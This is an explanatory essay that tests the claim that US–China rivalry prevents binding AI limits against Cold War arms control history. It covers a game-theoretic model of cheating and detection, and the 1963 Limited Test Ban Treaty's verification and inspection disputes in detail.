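# US–Soviet arms control treaties as a test of the claim that rivalry prevents binding limits on AI

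## The claim that rivalry prevents AI limits, and how Cold War treaties test it

As of December 2026, no treaty obliges the United States or China to limit the artificial intelligence (AI) that their companies and armed forces build. Many officials and analysts attribute this to the rivalry between the two countries, arguing that neither will hold back while the other might go ahead. The *race explanation* is the claim that this rivalry is the main reason no binding international limit on AI exists. A *binding limit* is a legal obligation between states not to build, test, deploy or use something, which excludes pledges and dialogues.

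The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals too, with thousands of nuclear weapons pointed at each other. Yet between 1963 and 1987 they signed agreements that limited nuclear weapons, nuclear tests or missile defences. Four of the best known test the claim that rivalry prevents binding limits on AI, though they test some versions of it much harder than others.

### The race explanation in its holders' words

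In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked AI companies to slow down together and urged governments to negotiate with China. President Donald Trump refused. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he also said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. On the same trip, he suggested that winning would itself help with the risks (*While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue*, 2026). His administration's AI website describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in super intelligence" (*President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*).

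In 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance, in the podcast episode *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said that he did not know, and that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up under the power of Chinese AI.

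The analysts Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the claim most bluntly. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, they argue that American and Chinese goals for the world order are fundamentally at odds, and that states will undermine any international framework that really restricts their ability to improve their relative standing. They advise denying China the technology and moving as fast as possible.

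These statements sound alike, but they support at least three different claims.

### Three versions

The *rivalry-alone version* holds that hostility between two great powers is enough to rule out binding limits, whatever the technology. Dodge and Hochberg come closest to this view when they write that no invention, AI or nuclear, can erase profound geopolitical differences. They draw on the late strategist Colin Gray, who held that arms races are about politics and argued in his book *House of Cards* that arms control must fail between states hostile enough to need it. If this is right, better satellites or treaty drafting would not make limits possible, because the obstacle is what the two states want.

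The more modest *conditional version* is that rivalry rules out limits when cheating is hard to detect, or when each side expects victory in the race to be decisive. Vance's answer fits this version because he worried that China might not pause, and proof that it had paused would have answered that worry. Wagman (2026) states the underlying rule in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*: restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is also constrained. She thinks a pact could meet that standard without trust.

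Both halves of the condition have some support in the case of AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, so two governments may disagree widely about who is ahead. They add that a sudden jump to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could give one state a decisive advantage. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, described such a world on PBS as one of several scenarios, in which AI systems improve themselves and the first country to reach that point keeps its lead.

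The *excuse version* holds that people cite rivalry when they oppose limits for other reasons. Abiri (2025) gives its fullest defence in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, arguing that the story of an AI race is a political tool that holds back regulation at home and reduces international initiatives to statements of principle. He argues that it persists because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple message. His evidence is mostly what people asked for when they mentioned China. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and in the same submission complained of burdensome state AI rules. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. The argument also predates current AI, since Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate appearance show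 that he planned to say breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

This is suggestive, but a convenient argument can still be a sincere one, and Abiri himself writes that national security concerns, and not only commercial interests, lie at the heart of the framing. Better evidence would be a case in which somebody's objection to limits survives when China drops out of the picture. Trump supplied something like it in September 2026. According to Garekar, he called the warnings about AI "a hoax". Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to want a limit even if China does not exist. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, is a more curious case. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) quotes him as holding that the United States must win the AI race to remain the leading power. Yet when Amodei called for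 a slowdown, Sacks replied that he would support a company's own decision to slow down, and accused Amodei of wanting rules that would hobble newer competitors. If the fear were only of losing ground to China, a voluntary slowdown by a leading American company ought to worry him as well. His complaint was about regulation. (He may of course have thought that other American companies would fill the gap.)

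All three versions can be partly true, each of different people, but they call for different remedies. If rivalry alone is the obstacle, negotiators are wasting their time until the rivalry ends. If the conditional version is right, work on detecting violations is very valuable. If rivalry is an excuse, the real obstacle is domestic.

### The Cold War in brief

The Cold War ran from the late 1940s to about 1991. It was mainly an ideological contest in which the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted its own political and economic model to prevail around the world. The two countries did not go to war with each other, but they backed opposite sides in wars such as those in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

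Each side relied on nuclear deterrence, trying to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. For the threat to work, enough weapons had to survive a surprise attack. By the late 1960s both sides had such forces, which created *mutual vulnerability*, meaning each could destroy the other even after being attacked first. Neither could expect to win a nuclear war, so even governments that detested each other shared an interest in not starting one.

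*Arms control* builds on that shared interest. It is cooperation between potential enemies to reduce the chance, damage or cost of war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1961 treated war as a non-zero-sum game in which both players can lose, so both can gain from a bargain. The definition doesn't require friendship or disarmament, and a treaty may leave both sides with enormous arsenals.

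Such a bargain needs *verification*, a way for each party to judge whether the other is keeping the agreement. For most of the Cold War this meant *national technical means*, a state's use of its own satellites, radar and seismic stations to monitor the other from outside its territory. The alternative is *on-site inspection*, in which foreign inspectors make checks inside a state's territory or facilities. Negotiators also argued constantly about *parity*, rough equality between the two sides in whatever was being limited, because a freeze suits the side that is ahead. Salib (2026) raises the same difficulty for AI in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expecting China to reject any deal that would keep it permanently in second place. The United States and the Soviet Union also feared *breakout*, in which one party leaves or violates an agreement and gains a decisive advantage before the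 other can respond.

The two countries signed other nuclear agreements in these years, but the four that serve as the test are these:

- 5 August 1963: the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which Britain also signed, banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.
- 26 May 1972: the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles.
- 26 May 1972: the Interim Agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles.
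- 8 December 1987: the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished a whole class of ground-launched missiles.

All four created legal obligations, unlike *confidence-building measures*, which are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or advance notification, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) puts the AI dialogue and the incident channel that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on in September 2026 in this weaker category, because they restrain nothing and have no means of verification or enforcement.

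### What the treaties can refute

Rivalry alone does not rule out binding limits. The United States and the Soviet Union were at least as hostile as the United States and China are, and they concluded at least four arms control treaties with binding limits.

The argument is valid, so a defender of the claim has to deny one of its premises. One option is to deny that the Cold War rivals were hostile enough when they signed. Sokov (2025), in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*, gives this some support, finding that arms control rose and fell with the wider relationship. But he also shows how much hostility the talks survived. American and Soviet delegations completed SALT I and the ABM Treaty during the Vietnam war, in which the Soviet Union was helping North Vietnam on a scale that Sokov judges greater than NATO's help to Ukraine today. The Nixon administration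 chose to limit the war's effect on the relationship, and another administration might not have. The test ban treaty came within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the closest the two countries came to nuclear war. Sokov thinks the period just after a crisis may even be especially favourable for arms control, because both sides want to restore stability quickly.

It is hard to argue that the American–Chinese rivalry is more intense than the American–Soviet one was. The United States and China trade on a scale that Washington and Moscow never approached, and they are not arming opposite sides in anything like Vietnam. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments might lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that active conflict between the two countries could make even basic diplomacy infeasible. Such a conflict would explain a future without AI limits,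 but it cannot explain why there were none in 2026, when the two presidents were still meeting.

A more serious reply is that the treaties did not really bind. Dodge and Hochberg maintain that the Soviet Union had an extremely poor record of compliance, while American institutions kept the United States honest, so the limits held only one side. This is truer of some treaties than others, and it matters because a limit that one party ignores is a weak counterexample. Still, most of what they say about the Cold War supports the conclusion that such treaties were bad for the United States, which does not show that rivalry prevents them, since governments sometimes sign unwise treaties. They also hold that China strongly favours international arms control on AI, partly because it is behind and partly because it intends to cheat. If so, one of the two rivals is willing to sign, and the obstacle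 is the expectation of cheating that nobody will catch or punish, as the conditional version of the claim holds.

The same applies to the other replies. If the treaties came only during thaws, or covered only weapons that neither side much wanted, then rivals can still agree in those circumstances. The claim that rivalry alone prevents binding limits then becomes a claim that rivalry prevents them under certain conditions, and the useful work is to find out what those conditions are.

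Another objection is that AI is a different kind of technology from nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature, reports that scholars tend to reserve the label "arms race" for military applications of AI rather than apply it to AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology with widespread civilian uses. This difference does not save the claim that rivalry alone prevents binding limits, since that claim was supposed to hold for any technology. It does mean that the treaties cannot show that an AI agreement is feasible.

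### Why the failures are needed

Four successful treaties are not enough to show what made agreement possible. In all four cases, both governments had nuclear weapons and feared nuclear war. But they also had nuclear weapons in the late 1950s, when they opened talks on a test ban and failed for years to agree on one. Fear of nuclear war, like any other condition that lasted throughout the Cold War, cannot by itself explain why they reached a treaty in 1963 and not in 1959.

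The remedy is to look at the many negotiations between the same two rivals that failed. Besides the early test ban talks, Sokov describes the talks on conventional forces in Europe, which began in the 1970s and stayed deadlocked until the parties negotiated a new mandate in the mid-1980s. The two countries signed the second SALT treaty in 1979, but President Carter withdrew it from ratification in the Senate after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. Talks on intermediate-range missiles opened in 1981, but the Soviet Union broke them off in 1983, the same autumn that Moscow apparently mistook a NATO exercise for preparations to attack.

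That last failure is especially informative because the two sides returned to negotiation in 1985 and signed the INF Treaty in 1987. The rivals and the class of weapon were the same, so rivalry alone cannot explain why the earlier talks failed and the later ones succeeded. Several things had changed in between, including the Soviet leadership, which makes it hard to isolate the cause. With so few cases, such comparisons are better at ruling out supposed requirements than at proving that any one condition produced a treaty. A condition was not necessary if a treaty was signed without it, and it was not sufficient if talks failed with it in place.

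Comparing successful and failed arms control talks can help show whether the conditional version or the excuse version of the claim fits AI better. Suppose the successful talks had features that the failed ones lacked. If AI lacks those features too, the conditional version gains support. If AI has them and there is still no limit, rivalry begins to look like an excuse, although neglect could also be the reason and can look much like bad faith from the outside. Sokov argues that a shared interest is never enough without a political decision to pursue it. By his account, the United States and Russia had a shared interest in arms control for a decade and a half and still failed to open proper negotiations.

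### A simple model of cheating

Game theory suggests that detection is one of the conditions that matter. Suppose two rivals have agreed to hold back and face the same choice again every round, which might be a year. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If one cheats undetected, the cheater gets 4 and the other gets, say, 1. If both race openly, each gets 2.

If the two sides play this game only once, it ends in a race. Whatever the other side does, each side scores higher by cheating. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other cheats. Both sides therefore end up with 2 when they could have had 3. This is a simple version of the argument that rivalry prevents limits on AI, and it would be a strong one if the United States and China faced this choice only once.

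Repetition changes the sums, because a side that cheats today can lose the agreement tomorrow. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with the present one. A government with a δ of 0.9 cares nearly as much about next year as about this year. Suppose that each side holds back until it discovers cheating, that discovery takes k rounds, and that after discovery both sides race for ever. An honest government then collects 3 in every round, which is worth

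3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A cheat collects 4 for k rounds and 2 in every round after that, which is worth

[4(1 − δ^k) + 2δ^k] / (1 − δ).

Honesty pays at least as well when 3 ≥ 4 − 2δ^k, or

δ^k ≥ (4 − 3) / (4 − 2) = 0.5.

The numerator is the gain per round from cheating, and the denominator is the difference in payoff between successful cheating and an open race. If discovery takes one round, δ must be at least 0.5, and this minimum rises quickly as discovery takes longer.

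| Rounds before discovery (k) | Smallest δ at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

For a government with a δ of 0.7, honesty is worth 10. If the other side would discover cheating after one round, cheating is worth about 8.7, so the government keeps its word. If discovery would take three rounds, cheating is worth about 11.0, so it breaks its word. The government is no more hostile or dishonest in the second case; only the speed of detection differs. Slow detection makes cheating more attractive because the cheat enjoys the extra gain for longer and the punishment comes later, when it counts for less. Each side can work this out about the other, so slow detection can stop an agreement before anybody has cheated. A larger gain from cheating has a similar effect.

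In this model, neither side trusts the other. Each keeps the agreement because it would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. Sokov can therefore say that the absence of trust is the reason to conclude verifiable treaties. The model is much simpler than reality, though. Real monitoring produces false alarms, and governments often answer a suspected violation with a complaint, whereas the players in the model would race forever.

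Even when δ is high and detection is fast, an open race remains a stable outcome, because racing is the best reply for a side that expects the other to race. The inequality specifies when restraint can last once it exists, but something else has to get the two sides there. In the Cold War, that was mostly negotiation. By Sokov's count, Washington and Moscow negotiated for all but about five of the years from 1969 to 1991, but for only about five years in the three decades after that.

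## The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963

From 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated over a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, but they could not agree on how many foreign inspections the Soviet Union should allow. In 1963 they settled for the first of the four treaties, a limited ban that still allowed underground tests. Because the same rivals reached this agreement within months of failing to reach the other, comparing the two shows fairly clearly what prevented the comprehensive ban.

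### Fallout and the first offers

On 28 February 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the South Pacific, in a test called Bravo. The testers expected a yield of 8 megatons (8 million tons of TNT) but got 15, about a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) summarises a military analysis from that May, which found that the explosion had contaminated some 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger human life. Fallout, the radioactive debris that drifts down after an explosion, reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died.

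Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear devices in the atmosphere. The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, denied that this harmed anyone's health, though its own internal studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food. A government study in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. In 1954 President Dwight Eisenhower complained to his advisers that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". Steiner's *The Test Ban and the 1956 Election* recounts how Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, drew on the public's fear of radiation when he proposed a halt to testing.

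Public opinion gave both governments a reason to appear willing to ban nuclear tests, whether or not they were. The Soviet Union first proposed a test ban in May 1955, as part of a plan that would also have closed all foreign military bases. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, treat the proposals of those years as propaganda. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, points out that the Soviet Union had just finished its own test series, while a long-planned American series was about to begin.

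Eisenhower wanted scientists to work out how to monitor a ban before diplomats negotiated one. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had dismissed such talks as a delaying tactic but accepted them that spring. The two sides disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, American officials thought promises to disarm were empty without controls, while Soviet officials thought controls without disarmament amounted to spying.

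### The Geneva experts

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva in July and August 1958. Scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries held 30 sessions and, to many people's surprise, agreed on a report. They proposed 170 control posts, mostly in and around Eurasia and North America, with instruments to pick up sound waves, ground tremors, radio signals and radioactive debris. The network would detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

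The report did not settle who would staff the posts or how the parties would decide whether a suspicious tremor needed an inspection. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* explains that the experts had to extrapolate the report's figures for underground tests from the seismic records of only one small American explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test of September 1957.

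The experts' findings were still enough for Eisenhower, who offered the next day to suspend testing for a year from 31 October, when treaty negotiations would open. All three powers then hurried to test before the deadline. The United States fired 37 shots in the Hardtack II series, and the Soviet Union fired 17 in September and October. The Soviet Union fired two more in the first days of November, but Eisenhower chose to overlook them.

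Hardtack II caused trouble for the negotiators. The American analysis of its underground explosions suggested that seismographs were much worse at distinguishing small tests from earthquakes than the experts had thought. In January 1959, Eisenhower's science adviser told him that the threshold for telling them apart looked more like 20 kilotons than five.

### Why an underground test can look like an earthquake

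A nuclear test in the atmosphere scatters debris that other countries can collect without entering the tester's territory, but a test deep underground may leave them only seismic waves to detect. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so every seismic station should first record a push. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, so some stations first record a push and others a pull. Seismologists can see this difference when the signal is strong, but background noise hides the first movement of a weak signal. The seismograph in Fairbanks, Alaska, recorded the Rainier test as a wiggle barely distinguishable from the noise.

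Small earthquakes are also far more common than large ones, so the difficulty of monitoring depends on how big a shock a small test makes. American and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to discuss this in November and December 1959 and fitted different lines to the same explosions. With Y for the yield in kilotons and M for the seismic magnitude, the two versions were

American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

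For a one-kiloton test, the American formula predicted a seismic magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula 4.2. The two formulas agree at about 45 kilotons, so the dispute was about small tests. The difference of about half a magnitude changed how many earthquakes a test could hide among. In 1958 the experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were larger than a one-kiloton test. The Americans now put the figure at 25,000, while the Soviets put it at 7,400 and then at 3,000.

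The Soviet scientists had reached their line by leaving out the smaller explosions and recalculating some magnitudes. They also rejected readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away as unreliable, and criticised the American seismograph. By Barth's account, no scientist on either side disagreed with their own delegation about the instrument.

The two sides also disagreed about whether underground tests could be muffled. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation and an opponent of a test ban, had calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity could reduce the shaking of the surrounding rock by as much as a factor of 300. A test 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb might then look like a one-kiloton explosion. Soviet scientists answered that a cavity would make no difference or would even strengthen the signal. Harold Brown, an adviser to the American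 delegation, reported that they accepted the theory in private conversation but denied it in the public sessions.

Latter was right about the physics. The physicist Hans Bethe, who wanted a test ban, examined the theory and defended it against the Soviets. But the method would be hard to use in practice. By one American estimate, muffling a ten-kiloton test required a cavity of about a million cubic metres, equivalent to a sphere some 125 metres across. The tester would also have to dig it without being noticed. John McCloy, one of the government's disarmament advisers, called the difficulties "almost insurmountable".

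The US Air Force office that analysed Hardtack II greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists rightly challenged the figures, and some Air Force scientists also doubted them, but the work was so secret that the error survived for several years. An American research programme called Project Vela exposed it in 1962. Part of the American case for more inspections was therefore mistaken during the years when a comprehensive ban was closest.

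### The moratorium and its collapse

For nearly three years the three powers carried out no full-scale nuclear tests. They had no inspectors and no control posts, and at the end of 1959 even the formal American commitment lapsed. Eisenhower declared the United States free to test and went on abstaining. (He did approve some experiments with a nuclear yield of less than a pound of TNT.)

By the spring of 1960, negotiators were close to a treaty that would have banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, which the Americans took to mean about 20 kilotons. A temporary moratorium would have covered smaller underground tests. At a summit in Paris in May, the leaders were to settle the length of the moratorium and the number of inspections. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and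 the summit collapsed. Goodby, an American diplomat who worked on the test ban, thinks the incident ended Eisenhower's last chance of an agreement.

President John F. Kennedy took over the negotiations in 1961. His military wanted to test and feared that the Soviets were already doing so in secret. American intelligence agencies thought secret Soviet tests were unlikely, because exposure would have done Moscow too much political damage. When Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna that June, Khrushchev threatened Western access to West Berlin and refused to accept more than three inspections a year. Back home, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the main question was how to end the talks "so that the Soviets would seem to be responsible".

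On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and over three months it exploded 31 devices, according to the JFK Library. One of them, at 50 megatons or more, was the largest bomb in history. A Soviet negotiator said that the United States was ahead in weapons development and that his country could not let it keep the advantage. The United States resumed underground tests in September and atmospheric tests the following April. In 1962 the four nuclear powers, now including France, carried out a record 178 tests.

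McDonnell attributes the collapse to three changes: cheating had come to look easier, officials worried more about who would gain from it, and leaders on both sides had turned from seeking a lasting treaty to winning the argument over who was to blame. This supports the conditional version of the race explanation. But the Soviet government ended the moratorium openly, rather than through the secret cheating American sceptics had feared. It announced that it would resume testing and then tested in the atmosphere, and no number of inspectors would have stopped it. The risk of detection deters a government only if it wants to keep the agreement. In August 1961 the Soviet Union was behind in weapons and in the middle of a crisis over Berlin, and it evidently preferred to test.

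### Twenty inspections or three

An on-site inspection under the comprehensive ban would have sent a team to where a suspicious tremor started. At first the Soviets demanded a veto over each inspection. In May 1959 Khrushchev instead suggested a fixed yearly quota, which he said need not be large because the mere possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect". From then on the two sides argued about how many inspections to allow each year.

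| Date | Inspections a year, US position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | No new figure | None |
| December 1962 to January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| July 1963 | Inspections in principle, number left open | None |

American officials proposed 20 inspections because they expected roughly 100 unidentified shocks a year in the Soviet Union above the 4.75 threshold and wanted to inspect a fifth of them. Suppose five of those 100 shocks were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test site. The chance of catching at least one test would then be 68 percent with 20 inspections, 31 percent with seven and 14 percent with three. Real inspectors would have chosen sites better than at random, because they could have used information from satellites and spies. But they might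 have failed to recognise a test site, since Brown thought a visit was very unlikely to find proof. By 1963 Project Vela had reduced the number of shocks that needed explaining, which justified part of the fall in the American figure.

The Soviet government would have had a fair chance of hiding a test under either three or seven on-site inspections a year. Whether either number was adequate depends on whether the risk of exposure would have deterred the Soviets from cheating. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, says that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was prepared to accept, and that neither came from a seismologist.

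Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (2003) follows the test ban talks from Eisenhower to Clinton and argues that American assumptions about verification shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreements. Evidence about the limits of instruments and the difficulty and risks of evasion rules out some positions, but politicians still have to decide how much of the remaining risk is tolerable. In the dispute over whether the Soviets could hide tests in underground cavities, for example, both sides relied on the same physics. Opponents of a ban assumed that the Soviets could find the right rock, dig the hole and hide the excavated rock, and argued that any remaining chance of cheating was reason enough to reject a ban. Supporters stressed how hard all this would be and the consequences of being caught.

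American officials disagreed in this way. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, was content with an imperfect system that gave "a reasonable level of deterrence". Conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted one with no gaps. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, judged that the United States ran a greater risk without a treaty than with a flawed one. Kennedy privately authorised his negotiators to accept as few as five inspections. He could hardly accept three, because most of the officials involved doubted that the Senate would ratify such a treaty, as Goodby recalled in an interview for ADST, an oral history project on American diplomacy.

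The number of inspections mattered less to the Soviet Union than having inspectors in the country at all. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that, had Moscow let them in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He had exaggerated how many nuclear weapons the Soviet Union could deliver, and secrecy hid this. His suspicion that inspectors would spy was also partly justified. Eisenhower had spoken of inspection as a way to place "qualified observers" inside the Soviet Union, apart from its use in checking on tests. In late 1962 the KGB caught Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who had been passing military secrets to the West. Access that would have reassured the United States would also have exposed the Soviet Union, so in this case the rivalry did prevent a limit.

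Verification was also, to some extent, an excuse. A State Department official said at a White House meeting in February 1959 that the Americans no longer expected an acceptable agreement and now aimed to avoid the blame for failure. Later that year General Alfred Gruenther warned that many people abroad saw the fuss over underground tests as a device for getting out of the talks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, told McNamara in April 1963 that only energetic testing "in all environments" could keep the United States ahead. Even perfect verification would not have met that objection. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article that shares Gallagher's title, argues more harshly that the main obstacle in the 1980s was the unwillingness of several administrations to consider further limits, and that opponents of those limits used doubts about seismology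 as a cover. That charge goes too far for the earlier period, because Eisenhower and Kennedy kept lowering their demands, which presidents looking for a pretext would have had little reason to do.

### From Cuba to Moscow

The Cuban Missile Crisis began in October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. As they ended the crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wrote of returning to arms control. "Perhaps now, as we step back from danger," Kennedy wrote, they could make real progress.

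On 19 December Khrushchev wrote that he would accept two or three inspections after all, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered to settle for two to four. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and his aide at the meetings backed him, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In January talks, the Americans wanted to discuss what inspectors could do before discussing a number, but the Soviets would discuss only the number. By March Khrushchev was telling the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection to his offer, and that Western scientists who wanted inspections were trying to bring in spies.

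The West had already offered an alternative that needed no inspectors. Eisenhower proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere in April 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, did so again in September 1961. In the summer of 1962 Goodby and a junior colleague, Thomas Pickering, drafted a treaty covering the atmosphere, space and the oceans, which the West offered that August alongside a comprehensive one. The Soviet Union rejected all three offers. Removing the inspectors was therefore not enough, and something else had to change between August 1962, when Khrushchev turned the draft down, and July 1963, when he accepted nearly the same text.

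The Cuban missile crisis is the obvious candidate to explain the treaty, and it fits Sokov's suggestion that the months after a crisis favour arms control. But earlier crises had hurt arms control. The U-2 incident wrecked a near-agreement in 1960, and the Berlin crisis helped end the testing moratorium in 1961. The Cuban crisis differed because it made both leaders fear a war that neither wanted. Even so, the talks stalled in another dispute over the number of inspections. They moved forward only after secret letters between Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev, and then a public gesture.

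On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy called for an end to the Cold War, announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet authorities broadcast the speech in translation and let newspapers print it. Khrushchev called it the best by any American president since Roosevelt. On 2 July, in East Berlin, he said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests.

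Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat whom Khrushchev knew and respected. Harriman and his British counterpart, Lord Hailsham, raised the comprehensive ban at the first meeting on 15 July, and Khrushchev withdrew even his earlier offer of two or three inspections. He said that assurances against spying reminded him of a cat promising to eat the mice and leave the bacon alone. The Americans saw another sign that he meant it when Soviet geophysicists they knew, who understood underground testing, did not answer their telephone calls.

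The limited treaty took ten days to negotiate. Each party could monitor it with its own national technical means, without the other's cooperation, because debris, sound waves and flashes of light travel far beyond a tester's borders. American acoustic sensors had detected the first Soviet test of September 1961 almost as soon as it happened. The treaty made no provision for inspectors. Underground tests remained legal as long as no radioactive debris fell outside the tester's territory.

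The Americans wanted to allow peaceful nuclear explosions, for jobs such as digging canals, and they wanted a right to withdraw if another country's tests endangered them. They gave up the first to get the second, which they considered essential for Senate approval. The Soviets wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but agreed not to make the treaty depend on it. Foreign ministers signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August.

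### What each side wanted

Both governments wanted to end the outcry over fallout, but they also had other motives, some of which concerned third countries. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states could have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he worried most about China. His advisers considered military action against the Chinese nuclear programme, and he told Harriman to sound out Khrushchev about joint action. Khrushchev showed no interest, but he did want to isolate China, whose quarrel with Moscow worsened during the treaty talks. At a reception, the wife of the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the American ambassador that the treaty would let Moscow call Beijing to account when China tested its first bomb.

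The Soviets feared a nuclear-armed West Germany much as the Americans feared a nuclear-armed China. The United States was planning a nuclear-armed NATO fleet in which West Germans would serve, partly to satisfy any German desire for nuclear weapons, but Moscow saw the fleet as a step towards a German bomb. A test ban would make such a bomb harder to develop. Each superpower thus had a state it wanted to keep from getting nuclear weapons, and accepting limits themselves helped them put pressure on others.

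Military advantage also mattered, and neither side could be sure that the treaty favoured it. McNamara had argued in 1962 that the United States was ahead in small, efficient weapons and that a comprehensive ban would probably preserve its lead. As McDonnell notes, this makes it puzzling that the Soviet Union, which was behind, had proposed the moratorium in 1958. The limited ban was less favourable to the Americans in one respect, because the Joint Chiefs thought the Soviets were ahead in testing very large bombs, which nobody could test underground.

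### The price of ratification

American treaties need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and open opposition from the Joint Chiefs would probably have sunk this one. They gave their support on four conditions:

- an aggressive programme of underground testing
- well-funded weapons laboratories
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests if national security required it
- better monitoring of other countries' nuclear activities

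The third condition guarded against breakout. Until 1993, the United States kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff ready for an emergency return to atmospheric testing, at a total cost of $1.6 billion to $3 billion. The first condition did the most harm to arms control, because it committed Kennedy to continuing the competition that the treaty might have slowed. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September 1963 by 80 votes to 19.

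### What the treaty stopped

The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958 and many more in 1961 and 1962. France and China refused to sign. France exploded about 50 devices in the atmosphere over the South Pacific by the mid-1970s. China held its first test in October 1964 and another 22 atmospheric tests by 1980.

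The two superpowers kept developing weapons after the treaty, carrying out more than a thousand underground tests between them over the next three decades. Kimball and Boese think the treaty may even have made a comprehensive ban less likely, because people stopped pressing for one once fallout no longer contaminated their milk. The nuclear powers signed a comprehensive treaty in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. The United States has observed its own moratorium on nuclear tests since 1992, though Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, quotes Trump's October 2025 announcement that he had ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

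Critics have concluded that the superpowers gave up only what they no longer needed. Around 1970, an essay in The New York Review of Books called the treaty the outstanding example of disarmament talks as a "theater of delusion". Some evidence supports them. An article in War on the Rocks notes that by 1958 better underground methods had relieved some of the pressure to test in the open air, and McNamara told Kennedy that an atmospheric ban would let the United States keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating.

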